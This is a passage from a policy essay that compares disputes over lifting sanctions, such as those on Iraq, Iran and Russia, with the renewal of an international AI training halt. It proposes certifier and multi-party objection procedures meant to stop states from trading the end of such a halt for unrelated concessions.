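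The governments agreed on 22 September, the day the extension ran out. They removed both men and renewed more than 3,000 other listings for three years. Latvia had opposed the removals, but it abstained, which does not block a unanimous decision. Its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, called this a lesser evil than the collapse of the sanctions.

The next day Azerbaijan's president pardoned twenty people, including Martin Ryan, a Frenchman sentenced to ten years for spying, which he denied. Another French prisoner, Anass Derraz, was not among them. Azerbaijan attributed the pardons to the prisoners' health, family circumstances and similar grounds. But the timing and the diplomat's account suggest an exchange, and Meduza's *‘A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy’* (2026) describes the pardons that way.

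France's demand was unrelated to Russia's war, because freeing a prisoner in Baku does not change what Usmanov did for the Russian government. Luxembourg's demand did arise from the sanctions, but the size of Fridman's claim is not evidence about his ties to the Kremlin. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said nothing had changed about the two men, according to Il Foglio's *The EU has finally removed Putin’s oligarch friends from the blacklist* (2026).

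France was also in court defending the freeze on the central bank's money around this time, so even a government that supports a restriction may use its renewal to get something else.

The states that opposed the removals got a longer renewal term in return. A spokesperson for Ireland, which chaired the talks, said the longer term "enhances the durability and predictability" of the sanctions, according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026). If the economic sanctions stay on an annual cycle, the two sets of sanctions will require four renewals over three years, instead of the twelve required under the old schedule.

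### Who gains from a deadline

EU sanctions on Russia lapse unless all 27 governments agree to renew them, so the government least keen to keep them has the leverage. Under a reverse veto, the sanctions would continue until every government agreed to lift them, and the keenest government would have the leverage instead. A short sunset clause lets the least keen government use its leverage more often.

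How much the holdout government can get depends on how much the others fear a lapse in the sanctions and whether they believe the threat. Suppose a lapse would make the others lose 100 units. If they see a 5% chance that the holdout will let the sanctions end, they should give up at most 5 units to remove that risk, and at 50% they should give up at most 50. In January 2025 Hungary got only a vague statement, perhaps because the others doubted that it would carry out its threat. It depended on them for trade and EU funds, and it had backed down before.

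If an AI halt were about to expire while the danger remained, the state least worried about AI, or most confident of winning a race, would have the same leverage over renewal. It would not have to dispute the certifier's report, and a more alarming report would strengthen its position because the other members would have more to lose if the halt lapsed. If the United States and China were the only members, the holdout's threat would probably be easier to believe than Hungary's, because the holdout would not depend on the other state as Hungary depended on the EU.

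A lapse in an AI halt could also be harder to reverse than a lapse in sanctions. If the EU's list had expired, the governments could have listed the same people again a week later, although some of the money would have been moved by then. If a halt lapsed for a few months, a developer might finish training the kind of system the halt was meant to prevent, and renewing the halt would not undo that.

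In March 2025 and September 2026 the EU secured renewal by granting exemptions from the sanctions themselves. It could remove two billionaires and still have more than 3,000 names on the list. An exemption from an AI halt could do far more damage, because a single training run might be enough to produce the kind of system the halt was meant to prevent. Letting a state complete one run in exchange for renewing the halt would be much more dangerous than granting it lower tariffs.

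The EU's experience also offers some reassurance, because the economic sanctions have survived every deadline since 2014 and most of the concessions in these disputes were small. But when the governments wanted to protect the central bank's money from a veto, they could use another article of a treaty they had already signed. The parties to an AI halt would have no such alternative unless they had written one into the agreement. If one government refused to extend Finke's five-year halt, for example, the others could not switch to a majority vote without its consent.

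## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the six historical cases, at least one government could extend a restriction or let it lapse, and observers had reason to think someone wanted an unrelated concession in exchange for letting it end or continue.

| Case | Who could block | Default rule | Precision of conditions | Certifier | Outside demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
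| Iraq | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Continues | Fairly precise for exports, vague for imports | UN inspectors and the IAEA, without power to end the sanctions | Saddam Hussein's removal | Lifted after an invasion removed him |
| Libya | Any permanent member, but only over the final lifting | Stays suspended, but not lifted | Precise on the suspects, loose on compensation | UN Secretary-General | More money for the UTA families | Lifted after a short delay; Libya paid later |
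| Iran | Nobody over UN relief in 2016; the US president over American relief | UN sanctions ended on a report; American waivers lapsed unless renewed | Precise | IAEA | Missiles, armed groups, detainees | US left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Japanese seafood | China | Continues | Vague | None that China had to accept | Retraction of remarks on Taiwan, never a stated condition | Partly lifted, then stopped again |
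| Chips and rare earths | Each government, over its own controls | Controls continue; suspensions lapse | None written | None | Relief from the other side's controls; payments | Both governments relaxed some controls |
| EU sanctions on Russia | Any of 27 governments, over renewal | Lapses, except the freeze on the central bank's money | Loose, except for the central bank's money | None for renewals | Gas, removals from the list, prisoners | Renewed each time, mostly for small concessions |

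### Four explanations for linkage

Vague conditions explain some of these demands. China promised to restore seafood imports without saying which test results would be good enough, so Japan could not easily prove it had met the terms. American officials who wanted Saddam gone could cite the loosely worded test for Iraq's imports. *Easier In than Out* (2023), an archival study of how the Iraq sanctions ended, found that the governments behind them disagreed significantly over what Iraq had to do. It also found that the United States treated lifting the sanctions as all or nothing, which made it harder to ease them in stages.

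But precise conditions did not prevent linkage. The conditions for ending Iraq's export ban were fairly specific, and the United States still asked for more. It left the Iran deal while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was carrying out its commitments. Hungary's demand for gas did not rest on any wording in the EU sanctions, because Hungary could vote no without citing the text. Precision mostly made unrelated demands easier to recognise. Iraq's ambassador could quote paragraph 22 against the American secretary of state, while Japan has no comparable sentence to quote against China.

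There is better evidence that one state's power to block matters, because some of the cases allow a comparison in which little else changed. France and Germany both wanted Libya to compensate victims of bombings, but only France had a veto, and only France delayed the vote. UN sanctions relief for Iran needed no vote and began on schedule, but the US president had to keep renewing American relief and used the renewals to press wider demands. Neither comparison is perfect, because the bombing in Berlin killed far fewer people than the one over Niger, and the United States had changed presidents by the time it left the Iran deal.

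States often have the power to block and don't use it to press unrelated demands, so that power can't be the whole explanation. In 2003 the United States had more complaints against Libya than France did, but abstained. Any EU government could have held up the renewals of 2025 and 2026, but only four made the demands described earlier.

How much a state loses from delay helps explain whether it holds out. China could buy its fish elsewhere. France and Russia had signed contracts with Iraq that would take effect when sanctions ended, and *Iraq Sanctions*, from the United States Institute of Peace, describes this as an incentive to lift the sanctions sooner. The United States and Britain had no comparable reason to hurry. Washington let the UN lift its sanctions on Libya when delay would have held up payments to American families. It also relaxed its export control on the H20 chip after a shortage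 of Chinese magnets closed a Ford factory.

Cost explains Trump's decision to restore sanctions on Iran less well, since ending them had offered American companies business. Julia Grauvogel and Hana Attia, writing for the German research institute GIGA (2019), attribute the decision partly to symbolism, because Trump saw sanctions relief as welcoming back a rogue state. Cost doesn't fully explain Hungary's behavior either, because it kept threatening to block renewals even though it depends on the other EU members.

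The absence of a deadline fits Iraq and the 2023 seafood ban, neither of which had an end date. The EU sanctions count against this explanation, because their deadlines gave Hungary and France their opportunities. Deadlines may affect how long a dispute lasts more than whether it happens. The EU governments settled their disputes within days or weeks, while American insistence that Saddam go outlasted two presidencies. But the EU disputes were also over much smaller demands.

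Linkage therefore seems most likely when a state can block alone and loses little by waiting. Vague conditions give that state a pretext, and the default rule determines whether it threatens to prolong the restriction or to let it lapse. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors that often occur together, so this is only the most plausible reading of them.

### Evidence from larger samples

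*International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2021) records whether and how sanctions ended in 399 cases between 1990 and 2018, including sanctions already in force in 1990 and others that had not ended by 2018. It includes every case in which the EU, the UN, the United States or a regional organisation imposed sanctions. If several of these imposed sanctions on the same country, each counts as a separate case. Attia and Grauvogel relied mainly on official documents, from which they recorded expiry dates, review clauses and the requirements for lifting the sanctions.

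Their 2019 paper for GIGA used an earlier edition with 292 cases, of which about 85% had ended by 2018. Fewer than half ended because the target made meaningful concessions. Governments often gave up on sanctions that had not worked, especially after a change of leadership. In 2009, for example, Barack Obama lifted sanctions on 44 countries that had refused to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court. In more than 43% of cases, governments removed the sanctions gradually.

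The same paper reports that more than a third of the American documents stated no clear objectives, only 5% had an expiry date and about 10% had a review clause. Most UN sanctions had both review clauses and clear requirements for relief, yet they lasted seven years on average, only a year less than American ones. This suggests that clear requirements do not guarantee a quick end, though the comparison is rough because most UN sanctions concern armed conflicts, which can take a long time to settle.

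Clear requirements for lifting sanctions may make the target more likely to comply. In a thesis on all 245 American cases in the dataset, Hedman found that they raised the chance of success, especially when the sanctions were new. Expiry dates and oversight bodies had no statistically significant effect, and clear review clauses seemed to lower the chance of success, though not consistently. But governments may write clear requirements mainly when they are asking for something easy, which would produce the same result. Hedman also counted sanctions as successful if they achieved their aim, so the thesis does not measure whether governments lifted them promptly once the target had complied.

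*Easier In than Out* used data on EU, UN and US sanctions from 1990 to 2018 and found that review and sunset clauses became significantly more common after the Iraq embargo. This does not necessarily mean that linkage has become rarer, because a sunset clause can create new openings for it, as the EU's experience with Russia shows.

The evidence on changing goals is less direct. Vlasova notes in *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* that goals can change as sanctions drag on, drawing on the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022. *Economic Sanctions* (2024), a working paper, reports that goals other than security, such as human rights, have become much more common since 1990. That could happen without any government changing its demands, if newer sanctions began with different goals. Some sanctions do last long enough for their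 goals to change, since 5.4% of those begun in the 1950s are still in place. Sabatini and Isard (2025) report concern among scholars and policymakers that multiple or competing goals create unrealistic expectations of what sanctions can do.

These datasets were not built to find linkage. Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest's *The termination of international sanctions* distinguishes endings in which the target complies from endings in which the government that imposed the sanctions gives up. Neither category fits well when a government lifts sanctions in return for an unrelated concession. But outside interests appear in individual cases. According to GIGA, while the EU was easing its sanctions on Zimbabwe between 2010 and 2014, Belgium wanted diamond companies taken off the list for commercial reasons, and Britain wanted to keep the sanctions because of human rights abuses.

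The six cases in the table can't show how common linkage is either, because in all of them somebody alleged it or had reason to suspect it. Iraq is also an extreme case. The sanctions lasted almost thirteen years, among the longest the UN had imposed, according to Uppsala University's *UN Sanctions against Iraq*. A fairer sample would include restrictions that ended without such a dispute. The African Union suspended Mauritania, Guinea and Niger after coups, and in each case its sanctions ended within about two years, after political leaders had agreed to return power to civilians. GIGA mentions no unrelated demands in those cases, although it was not looking for them. The table could also make linkage look rarer than it is, because a state that gives in quickly to an unrelated demand may leave no visible dispute for researchers to find.

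### What blocked parties do when lifting seems out of reach

A state that expects a restriction to continue whatever it does has less reason to cooperate. In The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the American who led the 2004 investigation of Iraq's weapons programmes recalls a conversation with Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's most senior ministers. Aziz told him that after the bombing of December 1998, Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors, and chose sanctions without them.

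Iraq also tried to weaken the sanctions, partly by giving oil contracts to countries that might help. The sanctions were already crumbling when George W. Bush took office in January 2001, and his government soon proposed to allow most goods into Iraq and restrict only listed items. According to the same account, the government mainly wanted to keep France, Russia and other Council members behind some restrictions on Saddam. But by that summer Iraq seemed close to escaping the sanctions without giving up much. A blocking state may therefore have to ease a restriction to stop others from abandoning it, and even that may not be enough.

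Waiting was risky for Iraq as well. In 2002 Saddam still refused to readmit inspectors unless the Council explicitly promised to lift the sanctions. The former investigator thinks admitting them without conditions that year would very probably have weakened the push for war. Saddam's demand was understandable after the United States had kept changing its conditions for a decade, but it gave people who suspected him of rebuilding his weapons another reason for suspicion.

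Other blocked parties reacted in different ways. Iran stayed within its nuclear limits for a year after the American withdrawal, then began to break them. African states flew to Libya in defiance of the UN. At least one Japanese food company began to build a supply chain independent of China, which harmed no one's safety. In an AI halt, the loss of inspectors would probably be the most dangerous of these outcomes, because other states would no longer know whether the blocked state had resumed training.

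### Rhodesia, 1979: Britain acts before the Council votes

A state can also declare that a restriction has served its purpose and stop applying it. Britain did this in 1979 with the UN sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. The colony's white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. The Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions the following year and extended them to almost all trade in 1968. The sanctions had no end date, so any permanent member could veto a decision to lift them.

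In 1978 the Rhodesian government agreed with some black leaders to share power and hold elections, which took place in April 1979 without the main guerrilla movements. The UN Security Council had already declared any such internal settlement illegal. In resolution 445, adopted in March 1979, it expressed grave concern that some states wanted to send observers to the elections, a step that might give the government some legitimacy and eventually lead to the lifting of sanctions.

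Britain then brought the government and the guerrilla movements to talks at Lancaster House in London. In December the Rhodesian authorities agreed to return to British rule until new elections. A British governor arrived on 12 December, and the same day Britain's ambassador to the UN, Anthony Parsons, wrote to the president of the Security Council. He argued that the Council had imposed the sanctions because of an illegal situation, which Britain had now remedied. He said the measures had achieved their purpose, so Britain regarded the duty to apply them "as having been discharged" and was ending its own sanctions. The United States ended its sanctions four days later.

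The African states at the UN called Britain's decision "completely unacceptable and illegal" in a letter that the UN circulated. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the African states argued that only the Council could revoke the sanctions. They also disagreed that the sanctions had achieved their purpose, because they thought a colonial situation still existed. A British governor had ended the rebellion against Britain, but the majority had not yet elected a government.

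The parties signed the Lancaster House agreement on 21 December, and the UN Security Council voted the same day. *Resolution 460 (1979)* called on member states to end the sanctions and dissolved the committee that had overseen them. Thirteen Council members voted in favour, none against, and two abstained, including the Soviet Union. In its *Letter dated 21 December 1979*, the Soviet Union denounced Britain for acting alone.

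The wording of resolution 460 favours the African Group's legal position. If the sanctions had already ended on 12 December, the Council would not have needed to ask states to terminate them. The Council also based its request on the Lancaster House agreement, which the parties had not yet signed when Britain acted. But the Council imposed no penalty on Britain, which could have vetoed one.

Britain's argument offers a way around the reverse veto. If a restriction binds states only until it achieves its purpose, one permanent member cannot keep it in force indefinitely for some other reason. But each state would then judge for itself whether the purpose had been achieved, and a government that wanted to trade would have a motive to decide early that it had. In 1979 the objections concerned self-determination for Rhodesia's majority, which was central to the dispute. Britain was therefore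 avoiding a possible veto, and there is no sign that it was resisting an unrelated demand.

A party to an AI halt could make the same argument and resume training because, in its own judgement, the danger had passed. That would weaken a state that was blocking the end of the halt to win a trade concession, but it would equally weaken one that was refusing to resume because the systems were still unsafe. Rhodesia's settlement held and the country became independent in April 1980, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if Britain had acted too early.

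### How an AI halt would differ from sanctions

Sanctions restrict the target more than the states that impose them. An American president who kept sanctions on Iraq gave up some trade, but the United States could still sell its own oil and build its own weapons. In an AI halt, a state that blocked the end of the halt would have to keep its own training stopped too. This should make it harder to hold out, so threats might be rarer or shorter than in the sanctions cases. The exception is a state that benefits from the halt, perhaps because it is behind in AI or has other reasons to fear rapid change.

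The technology controls that the United States and China imposed on each other are a closer comparison in this respect, since each country suffered from the other's controls. Both relaxed some of their own within months. But each government could still decide how to use its own technology at home, which it could not do under a halt.

Sanctions also usually respond to something the target has done, and the target can often end them by changing its behaviour. The parties to an AI halt might all follow the rules and still be unable to resume because nobody knows how to make the next systems safe. Figures on how often sanctioned governments comply are therefore weak evidence of how often the conditions for ending a halt would be met on time.

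Public pressure might also differ. The Iraq embargo lost support partly because people could see how much ordinary Iraqis suffered. A halt would mostly deprive people of things that did not yet exist, such as treatments that a more capable system might have helped discover. A state that blocked the end of a halt might therefore face less criticism, although AI companies and their investors would notice their own losses.

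The cases differ most in how easily a mistaken decision to lift a restriction can be reversed. The Council lifted the Iraq sanctions in 2003 without certified disarmament, but it could have imposed new ones if inspectors had later found weapons. China reopened its market to Japanese seafood and stopped imports again within months. A decision to resume AI training may be much harder to reverse, because another halt would not remove a dangerous system that a developer had already trained.

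This makes it more reasonable for an AI halt to continue by default than for trade sanctions to do so. It would also make a blocking state harder to challenge, because the state could present almost any delay as caution. Even governments that suspected it of wanting lower tariffs might think an extra month without new AI systems was sensible, whereas they would easily recognise an unnecessary month without Japanese scallops as a waste.

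## Procedures that could keep unrelated demands out

If an AI halt continues by default, its parties need a way to end it that no single state can hold up. They cannot stop a government from asking for lower tariffs in exchange for ending the halt, but they can make its refusal matter less. States have tried this mostly in the UN Security Council and the WTO. Each procedure they tried made some demands harder to press but left a determined state other ways to press them.

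### A closed list of conditions

A closed list sets out the only conditions for ending a restriction, so a state that wants the restriction to continue has to point to a listed condition that remains unmet. The conditions for ending Iraq's export ban were close to a closed list, but MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995) explains that each permanent member could still define the objectives for itself. A closed list would have fixed the objectives but left each member its vote, so it works best alongside a rule that limits the veto.

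A list is more useful if its conditions are narrow. Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely AI would be to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, but governments could argue about the answer indefinitely. He also considers asking the council whether researchers have solved specific problems chosen in advance, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One condition might be that researchers can fully explain the outputs of a system above a given level of capability in terms of the concepts it computes with. A government would struggle to present a demand about tariffs as part of that condition. But researchers might solve every listed problem and still miss something dangerous, and Finke does not treat any of his sample conditions as sufficient on its own.

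If a new danger appears during the halt, the parties will want to add a condition for ending the halt, and a state could then propose an unrelated demand as a condition. The parties could let only the certifier propose new conditions and require it to explain which danger each would reduce. A state could also impose a separate restriction without changing the list of conditions, as the United States did when it used counter-terrorism powers against Iran's central bank.

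### Ending a measure by supermajority

Caron proposed to address the reverse veto by letting a supermajority of the Council end a measure even if a permanent member objected. If that took 12 of the 15 votes, four states would have to refuse together to keep the measure in force. According to Galbraith, Caron also meant to give the ten elected members more influence. None of the precedents she lists uses such a vote. The closest earlier case is the EU's majority rule for releasing the Russian central bank's money.

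A supermajority rule also makes each holdout's consent less valuable. Suppose eleven states want to end a measure and four do not. Under unanimity, the eleven must satisfy all four. If twelve votes are enough, they need only one more and can choose whichever state asks for least.

Four states could still bargain as a bloc, and a state with enough influence over the other three could recreate its veto that way. A threshold below unanimity would not help in a council of two, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it would let one state decide alone.

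### Ending a measure on an outside finding

Galbraith divides trigger terminations, like the one in the Iran resolution, into three parts: who can act, what standard they apply, and how long the measure lasts after they act.

| Clause | Who acts | Standard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the Taliban, resolution 1267 (1999) | UN Secretary-General | The Taliban have handed over Osama bin Laden | None |
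| Arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia, resolution 1021 (1995) | UN Secretary-General | Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia have signed the Dayton peace agreement | 90 to 180 days |
| Sanctions relief for Iran, resolution 2231 (2015) | Any state in the nuclear deal | The state "believes" there is significant non-performance | 30 days |

The Taliban never handed bin Laden over, and they no longer could after American forces killed him in 2011. By then the Council had changed and added to the original sanctions several times. An AI halt could have the same problem if a condition for ending it named a project or institution that no longer existed.

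The Yugoslav embargo ended in stages after the three governments signed the peace agreement in December 1995. States could supply most weapons after 90 days and heavy weapons after 180 days, unless the Council decided otherwise. Under a 1994 resolution on the same conflict, certain sanctions would stop for 100 days if the co-chairmen of a peace conference certified that conditions were met, but an adverse finding by the Secretary-General could bring them back within five days.

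Whoever can trigger the end of a measure gains bargaining power, and how much depends on the standard they must apply. The Secretary-General could hardly have asked the Taliban for anything beyond the surrender of one man, because his only task was to report whether they had done it. A state that may act on its own judgement can ask for a favour in return for changing that judgement. Galbraith therefore wants a stricter standard where the actor is more likely to act arbitrarily. A longer delay can also offset a less restrictive choice of actor. She suggests that a Secretary-General with wide discretion and a one-week delay could end a measure about as readily as two permanent members with a specific standard and a two-month delay.

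States can also pressure the person who makes the finding. A Secretary-General who wants a second term needs the permanent members' consent, and in 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali. The veto would give any later Secretary-General a reason to be careful, although that dispute was not about a trigger.

### Time limits after Iraq

*A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) described how the UN Security Council moved away from open-ended sanctions. In May 2000, for instance, the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. The two countries made peace that December, and the embargo lapsed the following May without a vote to end it.

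A time limit doesn't set criteria for the Council's vote on renewal. In 2001 the Council put a one-year limit on some sanctions against Liberia and announced that Liberia's compliance would influence any renewal. Galbraith doubts that anyone could enforce such a standard, because a member can vote however it likes.

Renewals give the Council regular occasions to adjust sanctions. In July 2023 it extended the sanctions on the Central African Republic but lifted the arms embargo on the country's security forces, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023). The sanctions on North Korea have no end date and have barely changed since 2017. China circulated a draft in October 2021 that would have eased them, and in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have tightened them.

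Linkage can return at each renewal, as it did in the EU. In the Security Council, renewal also needs nine votes, so even an elected member, which has no veto, could ask for something in return if its vote would be the ninth. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* expected the United States and its allies to have more trouble finding nine votes once Pakistan replaced Japan on the Council in 2025.

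A restriction can also continue by default while the mandate of the body monitoring it expires unless renewed. The North Korea sanctions continue indefinitely, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, as UN News reported in *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to require annual renewal, but they remained in force without the panel. If the mandate of the body certifying an AI halt lapsed in the same way, nobody could report that the conditions for ending the halt were met, and it could continue forever without any state voting to prolong it.

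### Removing names from the terrorist sanctions list

The Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State, whose assets every UN member must freeze. A committee with the same fifteen members as the Council manages the list by consensus. Any member could once keep a name on the list by refusing to agree to its removal, and a listed person had no independent body to turn to. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measures against one listed person, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because they violated his rights. The following year, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal.

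At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee. Resolution 1989 of June 2011 reversed the default. If the Ombudsperson now recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. A name stays on the list if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it.

Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, gives the results up to that month. The office had accepted 111 petitions, and 102 had completed the process. The committee had denied 31 of those and granted 71, which led to the removal of 66 individuals and 28 organisations. Four more people came off the list before their cases had finished, which suggests that some of the 71 might have succeeded under the old rule too.

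A permanent member can still have a case referred to the Council and veto it there, but it has to do so openly, against a reasoned report. By the time the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, left in 2015, no member had referred any of her recommendations to the Council, and the committee had never overruled one. Governments may have thought that a single name was not worth the trouble. They would have much more at stake in a decision to resume AI training, so they would probably use referral and the veto more often.

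States can still obstruct the process by withholding information. In the two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven states did not answer the Ombudsperson. Malanjum also reported that he could not shorten the information-gathering stage in the pending cases, because one of the states behind the listings opposed removal.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson also needs the Security Council's support. The Council renewed the office's mandate in June 2024 for 36 months, and any permanent member could veto the next renewal. During one vacancy, the office reported that it was operating informally until a new Ombudsperson took over.

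### Negative consensus at the World Trade Organization

Before 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every party to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade accepted it, including the state that had lost. The WTO's *Dispute Settlement Understanding* (1994) introduced negative consensus, under which members adopt a ruling unless all of them agree to reject it. The winner has no reason to agree, and members have never unanimously rejected a ruling. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to authorising retaliation against a state that ignores a ruling.

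Appointments to the Appellate Body still required ordinary consensus. The body had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. The United States blocked one member's reappointment in 2016 and then refused to agree to new appointments as vacancies arose. It complained that the body exceeded its authority, missed deadlines and let members finish cases after their terms ended. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear new appeals, and the last one left in November 2020.

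This gave losing states back much of the power that negative consensus had taken from them. A ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body with no members stays pending. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

The American complaints were mostly about how the body worked, so they were related to the blocked appointments. But a government could just as easily block appointments to get lower tariffs. In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up an alternative appeal procedure among themselves, which the United States did not join. Other states can replace a body that one member has disabled, but the replacement binds only the states that accept it. An AI halt agreement could name a substitute certifier from the start.

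### A procedure for a ten-party halt

Suppose ten states agree to an AI halt and want to combine these devices. They might adopt the following rules.

1. The agreement lists the conditions for raising the computation cap and states that no others count.
2. The certifier examines the conditions at fixed intervals and publishes its finding with reasons. The cap cannot rise without a favourable certificate.
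3. A favourable certificate starts a 60-day period. Any party can object in writing, on a listed safety ground such as evidence that a test was faulty.
4. The cap rises threefold at the end of the 60 days unless seven parties have objected. The certifier publishes every objection.
5. Each further rise needs a new certificate and another 60 days.

In the invented example at the start, the blocked state lost 10 units a month and would have lost 40 by conceding. Under this procedure, it waits only two months and loses 20 units, so it does better to refuse. The holdout cannot threaten anything worse unless six other parties join it.

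The blocked state should also consider the chance that the holdout's allies will join it. If seven objections would prolong the halt by a year, the blocked state would lose another 120 units. Giving up 40 units to avoid this makes sense only if it thinks the chance of seven objections is above one in three. The holdout would also have to win over its allies. If the seven shared the concession's value of 30 units equally, each would get about 4.3. If each lost 2 units for every month of delay, they could hold out for just over two months before losing more than they gained, compared with 15 months for the holdout alone.

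The parties should not be able to shorten the 60 days by unanimous consent, because any party could then demand up to 20 units for agreeing.

Raising the cap in stages also prolongs the blocked state's losses. Suppose four rises are needed, and each removes a quarter of the state's original monthly loss. The state then loses 20 units during the first waiting period, 15 during the second, 10 during the third and 5 during the last, or 50 in all. This loss results from caution, and no single state can profit from it.

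Choosing seven objections is a compromise between making obstruction hard and making a mistake easy to stop.

| Objections needed to stop a rise | Allies a holdout needs | Parties that can ensure a rise by not objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

If all ten governments had to object to block a certificate, the rule would be negative consensus. That rule suits trade rulings, where a mistake costs money, but in an AI halt it would let one eager government get a certificate approved over the objections of the other nine.

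### A mistaken certificate

If the certifier is wrong and only six governments notice, under the seven-party rule they cannot stop the cap from rising. The staged increases limit how far developers can go before the next certificate, though even a threefold rise might be enough to produce a dangerous system.

One improvement would let any four parties demand a single re-examination of up to 30 days by a separate team. Four parties could then seek something in return for not requesting it, but only up to 10 units, the amount the blocked state would lose by waiting another month. Even with the re-examination, the blocked state would lose 30 units by waiting, still less than the concession.

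The certifier also needs a way to correct itself after the 60 days. As in the 1994 Yugoslav resolution, an adverse finding could return the cap to its earlier level within days. Developers would have to stop any runs above that level, but systems already trained would still exist. The certifier should therefore have time to study the systems trained at one stage before certifying the next.

### A captured certifier

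A government that cannot block resumption by voting may try to influence the certifier. It could press for delay to win a concession, while a government that wants to resume could press for certification too early. Requiring two independent teams to agree would protect against early certification, but a government could then prolong the halt by influencing only one of them. If either team could certify alone, influencing one would be enough to end the halt early. With three teams and a rule that two must agree, nobody could control the result by influencing just one.

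The North Korea and WTO cases suggest protecting the certifier's existence too. Its mandate should last as long as the halt, and the parties should pay for its work in advance. New members could take office unless seven parties object. Existing members could stay until their replacements arrive, although the United States disliked a similar practice at the Appellate Body.

A state could also refuse to admit inspectors or answer questions. If the conditions required all ten states to secure their model weights, one state could prolong the halt by leaving its own weights unprotected. The certifier should therefore assess such conditions separately for each country, so that a state that refuses to cooperate holds back only its own developers. Separate assessment does not work for shared dangers, because a stolen model can harm everyone. In those cases, the certifier would have to judge whether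 the other states could safely proceed.

Gordon (2024) argues that the Iraq sanctions did so much damage partly because they were embedded in obscure bureaucratic procedures, including holds on contracts and the sanctions committee's consensus rule. Requiring states to publish a reason for every delay in ending a halt would make obstruction harder to hide. A state could still invent a respectable reason, but other governments could check it against the evidence.

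### Withdrawal and withheld chips

Once the certifier has approved a rise, a state has little reason to leave the agreement. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends, it would lose 40 units to delay by leaving and 20 by waiting out the 60 days. Before that approval, however, a state could threaten to leave unless the others paid it to stay. Requiring it to cite AI-related events as its reason for leaving would help only a little, given how freely North Korea interpreted a similar clause.

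Strict exit terms could deter this threat. They give extra leverage to a state that can block resumption, but not if no single state can block it and the certifier keeps working. The parties might still want an exception to these terms in case an outside state catches up. Finke thinks this is a likely way for circumstances to change so fundamentally that a party could leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

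A state that controls the supply of chips is harder to deal with because it can accept the certificate, make no objection and then refuse to sell the chips that developers need to use the higher cap. The 60-day rule does not help a blocked state that still loses 10 units a month, and that state should again give up 40 units if it expects the refusal to last more than four months.

The parties could agree not to tighten export rules on chips during the halt, except on listed safety grounds. Under such a standstill, the United States would have needed a listed ground for its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. A party that broke the standstill would have to keep its own developers under the old cap, so that the delay affected it too. Suppliers could also deliver chips early, and inspectors could keep them sealed until the certificate took effect.

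American officials would probably resist this, because they use chip controls to stay ahead of China as well as to reduce shared dangers. A standstill would also leave existing controls in place. The procedure therefore gives much more protection to a state that can make its own chips or already has them than to one that has to buy them.

### Would governments give up a veto?

Recent practice at the UN gives little reason to expect it. Vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report (2026). Russia cast four of the eight vetoes on them, the United States three and China one. Russia and the United States each cast two more in 2025.

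Yet the same governments have given up their vetoes in advance over particular decisions, including the suspension of sanctions on Libya, sanctions relief for Iran and the end of the Yugoslav arms embargo. Galbraith argues that a state with doubts about a measure is more likely to accept it if other states cannot later stop it from ending. This should matter even more in an AI halt, where each government has to consider that another state might block it.

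These precedents covered narrow decisions, and the states usually kept some other form of control. The United States had its national sanctions on Iran, and members of the terrorist sanctions committee can still refer a name to the Council. The United States and China would probably demand more than one vote in ten. As a compromise, the parties could agree that a rise is stopped if any seven of them object or if those two both object. Neither country could then stop a rise alone. The two might rarely agree, but they would be most likely to do so if the danger was plain to both.

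### Is automatic resumption safe?

Under these rules the halt cannot expire without a favourable certificate, so they are safer than a sunset clause. They are less safe than a veto if one government sees a danger that the certifier and most other governments have missed.

Lawyers have had a related argument about the Security Council. Danesh Sarooshi held that only the Council can decide that a threat to peace has ended, because the permanent members were always meant to have a veto over that decision. Galbraith answered that ending a measure is a smaller power than imposing one, since it can only end extraordinary action. Her argument is weaker for an AI halt, where ending the restriction could be more dangerous than imposing it.

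Suppose, using invented numbers, that one certificate in a hundred is wrong but still gets past the seven-party rule, and that each such mistake does 10,000 units of harm. If a single-state veto would stop a fifth of these mistakes, it would prevent an average of 20 units of harm per certificate. But the veto also allows linkage. If the blocked state always concedes at once, the two states in the earlier example together lose 10 units each time, and the veto is worth having. If the holdout instead causes a year of delay, they lose 144 units, and the veto is worth having only if this happens with fewer than about one certificate in seven.

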